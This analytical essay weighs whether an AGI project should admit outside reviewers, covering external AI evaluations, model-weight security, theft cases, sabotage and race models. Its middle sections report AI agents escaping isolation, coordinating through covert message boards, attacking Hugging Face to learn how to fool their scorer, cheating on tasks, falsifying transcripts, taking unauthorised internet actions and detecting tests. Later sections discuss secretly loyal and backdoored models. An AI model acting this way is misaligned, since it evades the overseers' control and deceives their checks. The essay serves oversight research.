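OpenAI's own tests were more reassuring. Taken together, they suggested that Astra breaks security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both claims can be true, because a model can break fewer rules on average but break one important rule more often, and the average won't show this. AISI's result doesn't prove that OpenAI had overlooked the behaviour, but nobody could have guessed it from OpenAI's summary. This is a fairly strong argument for having outsiders choose some of the tests.

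The result has weaknesses. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks. It considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation, which could bias the figures in either direction. A model may attack more freely if it treats the situation as unreal, or behave better if it detects that it may be observed.

The zero for GPT-5.5 is also less comforting than it looks. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing nothing in *n* runs is

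(1 − p)^n

A behaviour that occurs in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of being missed in 100 runs. One that occurs once in 10,000 runs needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

More test runs can reveal rare behaviour only if someone has thought of the right scenario. AISI used information from earlier incidents to assess the model and thinks it could greatly expand this approach. It calls the discovery of new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question". Outside reviewers are therefore currently better at checking whether a known failure has returned than at anticipating new ones, which might be fatal in an AGI.

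Some outside tests only agree with the developer's assessment. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on average in 59% of attempts at a set of long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, which agrees with OpenAI's own rating. This agreement is useful to a government that doesn't want to take the company's word for it, but it doesn't fix any flaws, and the project still has to trust the tester with its model.

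### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models. The public first learned of the breach from Hugging Face, before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that an internal research model was the main driver of the incident. Reviewers who looked only at released products could not have examined that model. This is good evidence for Kokotajlo's demand that outsiders get access to every model a company uses internally.

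OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at the company and spoke at some length with nine of its researchers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software repository, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

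Part of the cause was that some tasks were impossible. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They quickly worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated, so they tried to learn how to fool it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check.

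It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI would have missed, because the company was running its own investigation at the same time and drew partly on METR's work. The outsiders' clearest effect was on the evidence. METR first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR's second report noted that the data were incomplete, OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196. A shorter review would have left the investigators with less evidence and a worse understanding of it. The original plan was for a two-day visit, but they learned only during the third visit that a name they had taken for a phase of the agents' project belonged to an agent that was organising much of the work.

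OpenAI also decided what the investigation covered, excluding earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent similar incidents. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR could say whether anything important was missing. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

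METR knew that too unwelcome a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It says this affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. People who worried that reviewers would go easy on companies were therefore right that the pressure exists, and it affected even a group that kept the right to publish.

Several OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. An outsider reading ordinary internal transcripts that month might have asked what would happen if the agents used a board to plan something. For future investigations, METR wants far more access than permission to ask the model questions. According to The Decoder, it wants to be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar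 incidents.

### When the reviewers slip

In 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

The agents had live internet access so that the test would be realistic. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told them how they could use it, and AISI accepts that this may have been part of the cause. Anthropic's agents got into three organisations' systems that summer after a misconfiguration left a third party's testing environment connected to the internet.

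The earlier reviewer calculation assumed that a reviewer can do harm only by leaking, but anyone who runs a dangerous model can also let it loose by accident. This risk grows with the number of groups running the model, as it does with copies of a published system. Reviewers who only read documents don't add to it, and a project could reduce it by having all other reviewers work on the project's computers.

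Reviewers also misjudge what models can do. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a typical cost of $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first compromising the outer ones. AISI had built the network with a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its design.

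AISI deserves some credit for publishing all this. The misconfiguration makes it harder to judge how impressive the break-in was, but the prediction was far off. A project that based its safeguards on such a forecast could have been unprepared for its next model.

Models can also work out who is testing them. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified AISI by name and inferred who was operating it, despite measures meant to prevent this. In July it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Reviewers can partly avoid this problem by reading records of a model's ordinary work, which don't depend on the model mistaking a test for reality. But METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The examples it found were small experiments and easy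 to spot, but METR could not rule out more successful ones.

### Machines as reviewers

METR's three investigators did not have time to read all their material themselves, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it was lying. METR thinks a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

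Machines have done better at repairing flaws that people have already described. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to reduce, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents at a time worked on one failure in a small open model for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them and reading each other's results. Their score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

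share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls sharply if a method does badly on even one test. If a method closes 64% of the gap on two tests and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 43% but the geometric mean is only 16%.

For all ten failures, the agents' best method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic says that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and the humans $150.

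The comparison gives the agents an advantage. The humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents revised theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so part of it is luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

The more important limit is that somebody had already noticed all ten failures and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues say that the agents have nothing to improve where no test exists. A secret project could therefore use agents for much of the repair work that might otherwise require outsiders, and still not know which other failures to look for. The agents may also be able to work on models stronger than themselves. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 to a score of 65% on a broad behavioural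 audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

These results give some support to the suspicion that a thousand copies of one model are more like a single tester than a crowd. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic technique, and on power-seeking 95% did. This didn't obviously hurt their scores, and agents that explored more widely did not do better. But these problems were well studied, and a habit of following the published literature would be a greater handicap in a search for a flaw that isn't in it.

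About 2.4% of the methods involved cheating, usually rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The cheating monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so a project shouldn't assume that the same arrangement would catch an AGI that was trying hard to avoid it.

### The tenth reviewer and the thousandth

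None of these tests compared a small group of outsiders with a large one on the same system, so how much a tenth or a thousandth reviewer adds has to be inferred. It depends mostly on how hard the flaw is to find. The illustration below assumes that each reviewer searches independently for one 40-hour week and has the same chance of success in every hour. The first row is close to AISI's experience with universal jailbreaks, and the other rows are invented.

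| Average expert time to find the flaw | One reviewer | Ten reviewers | A thousand reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 99.7% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 2,000 hours | 2% | 18% | Nearly 100% |
| 200,000 hours | 0.02% | 0.2% | 18% |
| Nobody would recognise it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The tenth reviewer adds almost nothing if the flaw is one that experts find in a day. If the flaw takes 2,000 hours to find, the tenth reviewer helps nearly as much as the first, but the thousandth adds practically nothing. The thousandth reviewer still helps about as much as the early ones only in the third row.

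Even there, the project might be wrong to admit anybody. In the earlier calculation, a fatal flaw had a 30% chance of existing, and the risk of a leak from each new reviewer added about 0.0006 to the expected loss. In the third row, a reviewer's week of searching reduces the expected loss by only 0.00006, a tenth as much. A year of searching by the same person would reduce it by about 0.003, five times the harm from a leak, provided that a year's access didn't make a leak much more likely. So when a flaw is very hard to find, a few people who stay a long time are better than many who visit briefly. The limited experience of 2025 and 2026 is consistent with this. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say that continuing work with the institutes was more valuable than single evaluations, and METR needed its third visit. But the software bounties showed that people who stay with one system run out of new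 ideas.

Having many reviewers would help most with reading. If METR's 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading at normal speed would need 100 hours for each. Three investigators would take more than 20 years to read them all, while a thousand readers would take a little over three weeks. At $150 an hour, the reading would cost $19.5 million, about 50 times the value of the free model use METR received. Using a thousand readers would also give them all access to transcripts from which OpenAI was unwilling to publish more than a fixed number of excerpts.

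The thousandth reviewer might also think of a test that nobody else has, and could do so without access to the model. The 28 researchers in Chen and colleagues' study submitted their ideas in writing, and others carried them out. A project could collect proposals from thousands of strangers in the same way without showing them anything. The proposals would probably be weaker than they could be, because people who never see the results can't learn from them.

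## Theft and interference: what disclosure adds

A project that only collects ideas for tests from strangers reveals nothing. Most other kinds of review carry some risk, which should be judged by how much they increase the existing chance of theft or interference. Sharing a secret with a reviewer does much less harm if foreign spies already have it.

The reviewer calculation left this out, because it assumed that nobody would steal anything unless a reviewer leaked. Suppose instead that spies will get the weights with probability *b* whatever the project decides about review. If each of *n* reviewers leaks with probability 0.2%, they add this much to the chance of a theft:

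(1 − b) × (1 − 0.998^n)

For 100 reviewers, that is about 18% if *b* is zero, 9% if *b* is 50%, and less than 2% if *b* is 90%. The best number of reviewers in these three cases is 66, about 80 and about 112. The formula therefore implies that the worse a project's security is, the less it loses by inviting reviewers in. It also assumes that a second theft does no further harm. If a foreign government already has the weights and a reviewer then sells them to criminals, the second theft could easily be worse than the first.

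### How well developers can keep a secret

The usual scale for AI security comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the last. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the levels to research methods.

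| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the attacker's operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an employee has less money but more access |
| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources such as legal cover |
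| SL5 | The handful of operations the most capable states care about most | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND is more cautious about what the highest security level can achieve. A system at SL3 can "likely" stop its attackers, but a system at SL5 could only "plausibly" be claimed to stop most of them. Leading states can also try repeatedly, running standard operations more than 100 times a year. A defence that stops 90% of attempts has about a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts.

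AI companies don't publish their security levels, so the public must rely on estimates. In the 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, guessed that most leading developers had nearly finished SL2 and were approaching SL3, and that some were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 Substack post, puts leading developers at roughly SL3 and says Anthropic has taken some steps towards SL4, such as letting only approved programs run. SL5 is still mostly a plan, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. If these estimates are right, a determined state can probably steal from any of the leading companies.

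Kokotajlo has heard much the same from security staff inside the companies. In September 2025 he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that they had said, "Of course we're probably penetrated by the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] already". They added that China could take what it really wanted, and that their job was to make this difficult and annoying.

This is hearsay, and Kokotajlo doesn't say who these people were or how many he spoke to. The word "probably" suggests that they were assuming there was an intruder and had not caught one. Security staff may also have reason to stress the threat. But what they told him fits the estimates above, and several national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A project should therefore assume that *b* is substantial, though nobody outside the intelligence agencies can quantify it.

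### Existence, methods and weights

Disclosing that a system exists may change who tries to break in, though it doesn't help them do so. A state can make only a handful of operations its top priority. If a company convincingly announces an AGI, a state that had treated the company as a routine target might make it a top priority, and top-priority operations can have a hundred times the budget of routine ones. Secrecy prevents this only if the state doesn't find out another way, and it probably would if its spies were already reading the company's messages.

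Methods are harder to protect than weights because they can contain very little information. Participants in a workshop held for Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study said that some of the most important ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call. They gave the example of the attention mechanism, which nearly all modern language models use. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, stealing a year's worth of methods would help a thief about as much as nearly tripling its supply of chips.

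Outsiders can also work out some methods without stealing anything, for instance from a model's published test results or how quickly it answers. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before it responds, rivals know that this approach works. A company with products on the market reveals little by publishing another test score, but much more by explaining its training methods to reviewers, who still know those methods after their access ends. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about people, including employees who reveal information in casual conversation.

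Strong protection for methods also makes review harder. The main defence is to divide the work into compartments so that few people know everything. At the highest level, researchers may have to live on site and give up most travel, and nobody works across the most sensitive compartments. But a flaw could come from the way one team's data interacts with another team's training method, and only someone who sees both could find it. Thiergart also considers it an open question whether a model protected at SL5 could answer queries at all. If it couldn't, the ten thousand outside reviewers in Kokotajlo's plan would be unable to question it.

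A model's weights are relatively easy to guard because they fill terabytes and can stay on a few well-protected machines. But they are the most useful thing to steal, and may reveal the model's general design. Reviewers who question the model on the project's own computers never hold its weights, so they add much less to the risk of theft than reviewers who get copies.

Early leaks of leading models show the danger of giving copies to outsiders. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In both cases, the developer had given copies to outsiders. Meta sent its Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later the model appeared on a file-sharing network. The French company Mistral said in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models.

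### Thefts on record

An employee carried out the best-documented theft of AI secrets. According to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*, prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, of copying more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Ding was secretly working for two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge to make it look as if he were at the office. Google detected unauthorised uploads in December 2023. Ding pleaded not guilty to all 14 counts of economic espionage and trade-secret theft, but a San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026.

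Ding already had access to the files he copied, so openness had nothing to do with the theft. Closer supervision, or compartments that kept most of the files from him, might have stopped him.

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the hacker hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and had not taken customers' data. They may have been right, but no outsider could check for more than a year. Keeping a breach secret protects the company's reputation more than its technology, since the thief already knows what happened.

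A breach in April 2026 is more worrying for people who favour partial disclosure. Anthropic had given a contractor access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was releasing only to selected organisations. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used the contractor's access to reach the model on the day the limited release began. As far as is publicly known, the group didn't get the model's weights. But if an AGI project gave access to hundreds of outside groups, the security of that access would largely depend on the group with the weakest security.

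The largest accusations concern distillation, the copying of models through their answers. A White House memo in April 2026 accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation, according to Semafor's *US accuses China of AI theft*. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. According to Help Net Security, the agencies claim the companies had extracted billions of tokens of text through millions of requests since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

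China's Commerce Ministry called the US claims about distillation groundless, said that American companies use distillation too, and threatened countermeasures, according to Boston 25 News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had said sanctions would be "on the table" where distillation amounted to theft. The two governments seem to disagree more about whether distillation is theft than about whether it happens.

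Distillation of this kind depends on commercial access, so reviewers add almost nothing to the risk if anyone can pay to use the model. But they could be the only outsiders able to query an unreleased AGI, in which case any copying from its outputs would have to happen through them or through staff.

These cases suggest that employees and approved outsiders are at least as dangerous as hackers, but the sample is biased. Companies can trace a leak to a customer or find files in an employee's account, but if a state copies a model without being detected, there is no case to report.

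### Seizure by a government

RAND lists an armed break-in and a military takeover among the ways to steal model weights. It also notes that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. No company can hold off its own government's army, so a project that fears seizure has to either hide its work from the government or make sure there is little worth seizing.

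Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities makes nationalisation more likely, while openness about science and code makes it less likely. He adds that openness may encourage AI researchers to oppose control by governments or companies. If they did, a government that seized an AI project might struggle to keep its staff.

The second part of his argument is weaker for trained networks, because governments can control computing power to some extent, as Bostrom himself says. A government could ignore the code and take the data centres. It could also take the weights, unless the project had published those too.

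Events in 2026 give the first part some support. In September, several heads of AI companies publicly called for slower development. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a new American agency, AI Force, as President Trump's response to such calls. These public calls therefore seem to have prompted the government to act, though it created an agency rather than seizing a company.

Governments may also stop depending on companies' announcements. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, says an American executive order strengthens the state's claim to "see" and assess a model before anyone else. Once officials can inspect a model themselves, they learn little more from a public announcement. The announcement mainly informs legislators, courts and voters, who might restrain officials as well as the company. Bostrom's second claim remains untested because the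 leading American developers keep the code and weights of their best models private.

### Sabotage by a rival state

A foreign government can't easily seize an American AGI project, but it could damage one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that the threat of such damage could keep the peace. If one state tries to gain sole control of superhuman AI, its rivals can hack its training runs or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. Expecting this should deter every state from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

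The main objection is that a rival has to detect the attempt in time. A missile launch is obvious, but the decisive step in AI might be a new training method that looks like ordinary work from outside. A state that can't tell when its rival is close might attack too late, or attack a project that was never a threat. The objection is weaker if spies are already inside the companies, as Kokotajlo's contacts assume, but even an insider may not know which result will prove decisive.

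Openness about capabilities could therefore make a strike more or less likely. Suppose a rival attacks when

p × L > C

where *p* is the chance that the project is about to gain a decisive advantage, *L* is what the rival would then lose, and *C* is the cost of attacking. If the project truthfully reports its capabilities, the rival knows whether it is close. Say it is close in 20% of cases. As long as *L* is greater than *C*, the rival attacks an open project in those cases and leaves it alone in the rest. If the project is secret, the rival has to act on the 20% estimate every time. It always attacks if *C* is less than a fifth of *L*, and never attacks if *C* is more than that.

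Secrecy thus protects the project from attacks that are high-risk for the rival, such as a missile strike that might start a war. But it makes low-risk attacks more likely, because a rival that can corrupt a training run without being traced has little reason to wait for proof. A rival may not believe what a project discloses about itself, however, particularly a claim to be far behind. Outside reviewers could make such a claim more credible if the rival trusted them.

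Sharing methods could make sabotage more likely and more effective, but also easier to detect. Thiergart argues that the incentive to sabotage rises steeply when two countries are almost level and AI has started to speed up AI research, because a setback of only days or weeks could then leave the victim permanently behind. Sharing methods may create this situation by narrowing the gap between rivals. She adds that anyone who has stolen a company's methods can plan a more effective attack on it. Some attacks would only make training go slightly worse for months, using up money and chips. Outsiders who understood the methods might notice this damage.

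### Infiltration

A saboteur can join a project instead of breaking in. The best-known recent example is XZ Utils, a set of free compression programs included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years and became trusted enough to help run the project. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions with a hidden backdoor that could have let its owner take control of computers over the internet. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning in March, before the backdoor had reached most systems.

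This case can be used to argue for either openness or secrecy. Jia Tan got in because the project accepted help from strangers, and Freund, who had no connection to the project, could investigate because its code was public. But publishing the code had not been enough to expose the attack, because part of it was in test files that people don't normally read and another part appeared only in the packaged release. Freund found it while looking into slow logins, so the discovery owed a lot to luck.

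An AGI project can let outsiders read its work without letting them change it. An outsider might then notice sabotage, as Freund did with the xz backdoor, and it would be no easier for someone like Jia Tan, who planted that backdoor, to join the project. An infiltrator could still apply for a job, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include planted employees among their 44 routes to research secrets. They suggest that compartments would limit such a person to one part of the work. But compartments would also make it harder for colleagues to notice something odd outside their own part, which is how Freund found the backdoor.

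The backdoor Freund found also slowed the program down, a clue that reviewers of a neural network may not have. A model with a backdoor in its weights may behave normally until it receives the trigger, and under some conditions no efficient test will find the backdoor. Reviewers would do better to ask who changed the training data and whether a second person checked each change. They could find this out from the project's records without seeing the weights.

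### Tampering from the top

The people who run an AGI project have the best opportunity to tamper with the AGI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a model with a secret loyalty. The model appears to serve the company or the public but covertly advances one person's interests. If it helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Someone who wants to seize power normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or speak out. If AI systems do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, far fewer people are in a position to do so.

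Secrecy makes it easier for a chief executive to tamper with the project's model undetected. A project wants to find out if a spy has stolen its model, but there may be nobody checking for tampering by the chief executive, and the security staff work for the chief executive. In AI Futures Project's post on secret training, Kokotajlo imagines leaders who fear a trial over their earlier reckless decisions and ask their AI how to avoid one. He also lists decisions that a small group would make in private, such as whether the AI should side with the government or the company if the two come into conflict.

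Some protections against spies also make it harder to expose leaders. To stop leading states, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list measures that include monitoring staff, reviewing what they publish and setting rules for their use of social media. A company that reviews everything its employees publish can hardly let them criticise the safety case freely, as Kokotajlo wants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protected ways to report wrongdoing at a much lower security level, but these are of little use if the reports go to the wrongdoer. Another of their measures, a rule that nobody can reach the most sensitive material alone, would help against both spies and leaders. But the leaders could waive the rule for themselves unless somebody outside the company checked that they hadn't.

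Disclosure probably can't stop a skilled insider from planting a hidden loyalty in a model, but it can make the tampering harder to get away with. Outsiders who know the model's official goals can compare them with its behavior, and they can ask to see who approved each stage of its training. This doesn't require publishing the weights or telling rivals how to train a similar model.

### Meddling or legitimate control

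Most arguments for secrecy treat anyone who interferes with the project as a threat. That is reasonable for thieves and foreign saboteurs, but much less so for an elected government acting within its laws. People who would live with the consequences of AGI can fairly say that they never agreed to let a private company take the risk, and that their government is supposed to prevent that. The builders may reply that politicians don't understand the system and could hand it to someone less careful.

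Bostrom doesn't take a side on state control, but says its value may depend on who would otherwise control the AI. The form of control also matters. Another RAND report looks at how regulators in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries get companies to follow security standards. It identifies four elements: capable institutions with clear leadership, definite requirements, checks that companies meet them, and ways to enforce them. Unlike a company facing a raid, a company subject to rules like these knows in advance what officials may demand.

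Secrecy makes good control of the project less likely. If the project tells only the White House, as Kokotajlo expects, the government will have the power to take it over but little of the knowledge needed to judge it. If the project disclosed more widely, more people who might want to interfere would know about it, but they would have a better idea of when interference was justified.

The reviewer calculation can show what is at stake. Suppose that officials would permanently halt the project once they learned about it. If a fatal flaw remains, the halt prevents a loss of 1. If the system is safe, the halt destroys something useful, and 0.3 will do as an invented figure for that loss. If *q* is the chance that a fatal flaw remains, the halt reduces the expected loss by

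q − 0.3 × (1 − q)

This is positive if *q* is above about 23%. Before any review *q* is 30%, so halting the project is worth 0.09. After six reviewers *q* is 22%, and the halt does slightly more harm than good. After 66 reviewers *q* is about 1%, and the halt does a net harm of nearly 0.29. A careful project therefore has good reason to fear interference only if someone has checked its work. It also needs to convince officials that the checking was real, which is difficult if they don't know who the reviewers were or what they saw.

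The result depends heavily on what a safe AGI would be worth. Someone who thinks the world can do without one will put the loss from a mistaken halt near zero, and will favour stopping almost any project with a small chance of a fatal flaw. Another person, who expects AGI to save millions of lives, might put that loss at 1 and want a halt only if the chance of a flaw was above 50%. The two could agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether the government was meddling.

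If officials seize the system and run it instead of halting it, they will be running a system with the same flaw. The danger may even increase if they dismiss the people who understood the system or skip the remaining safety work to use it sooner.

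## Whether disclosure makes rivals race harder

Rivals can respond to a disclosure by hurrying and dropping some of their own precautions, even if they don't steal or attack anything. Nobody has measured how strongly AI companies would react to news of an AGI, so much of the argument rests on mathematical models of a race. In some of these models, competitors who know more about each other take more risks, and in others they don't.

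### Three states of knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams trying to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

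A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it thinks that success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much ability matters relative to risk-taking. If μ is large, ability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by taking risks. If μ is 1, the least able team can match a fully cautious team of the highest ability by abandoning safety.

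The teams settle into an equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its safety level alone. The levels they settle on depend on what they know.

**Nobody knows any capability, even their own.** All the teams then choose the same *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

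se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne)

**Each team knows only its own capability.** More capable teams can afford more safety. Suppose each team's safety is a fixed fraction *k* of its capability. Cutting safety by ε then lets a team overtake rivals who are up to ε/(1 − *k*) more capable than it is. Setting the gain equal to the extra risk gives

ke(n − 1) = 1 − k, so s = c/(ne − e + 1)

**Everyone knows everything.** Only the leader's margin Δ over the second team matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the second team has to cut its own below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team won't challenge if

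s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), so the leader can choose s = Δ/e

Safety can't go above 1 in any of the three cases. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. Armstrong and colleagues give general formulas and plot curves from them. The percentages below, for two teams, agree with those formulas, but Armstrong and colleagues didn't calculate them.

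| What the two teams know | μ = 1, e = 0.5 | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 3, e = 0.5 | μ = 3, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own | 56% | 67% | 8% | 15% |
| Both | 42% | 67% | 16% | 30% |

For example, if μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, a team that knows only its own capability *c* chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/1.5. The more capable of two teams has an average capability of 2/3, so its average safety level is 0.44 and the chance of disaster is 56%.

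Ignorance is always safest in this model, but no real project can choose it. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to that state, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies now test their own models constantly, so for them disclosure means moving from the second row to the third, which reduces the risk by a quarter in the first column and doubles it in the last.

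The difference comes from who takes risks. Teams that know only their own capability take risks if they are weak, while teams that also know their rivals' capabilities take risks if the race is close. In the first case, a disaster requires a weak winner, which means that all the teams were weak. When μ is 3 and *e* is 1, there is a 44% chance that both teams are weak enough to cut corners in the first case, and a 56% chance that the race is close enough for the leader to cut corners in the second. When μ is 1 and *e* is 0.5, even the most capable possible team would cut corners if it knew only its own capability, but a leader with full knowledge cuts none whenever it is more than 0.5 ahead.

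With *e* at 0.5, disclosure reduces the risk until μ reaches about 1.7 and increases it after that. Its effect shrinks with more competitors. With five teams instead of two, disclosure lowers the risk from 72% to 67% in the first column and raises it from 50% to 54% in the last. Adding the three teams raises the risk far more than disclosure changes it in either direction.

The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* states that the danger increases the more teams know about each other, and Bostrom later cited the model for that conclusion. His own model supports it if ability matters much more than risk-taking, or if the teams are bitter enemies, but the abstract doesn't mention these conditions. In the abstract of his 2017 paper, Bostrom says only that openness about capability could "possibly" tighten the competition.

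The model also leaves out the kind of disclosure an AGI project would be considering. In the model, all teams learn everything at once, while a real project would reveal its own position and might learn nothing in return. Announcing a large lead could make rivals give up, but announcing a small one could make them desperate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests some danger even with a large lead. If companies behave as the experiment's players did, a leader that announces its success may do harm by telling others that they are behind.

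### Room for luck

In Armstrong's model the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two countries. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first country wins with probability

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. Suppose two countries are level and one cuts its safety to gain a lead of 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% if *m* is 2, to 65% if *m* is 6, and to 99% if *m* is 50. Armstrong's race is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

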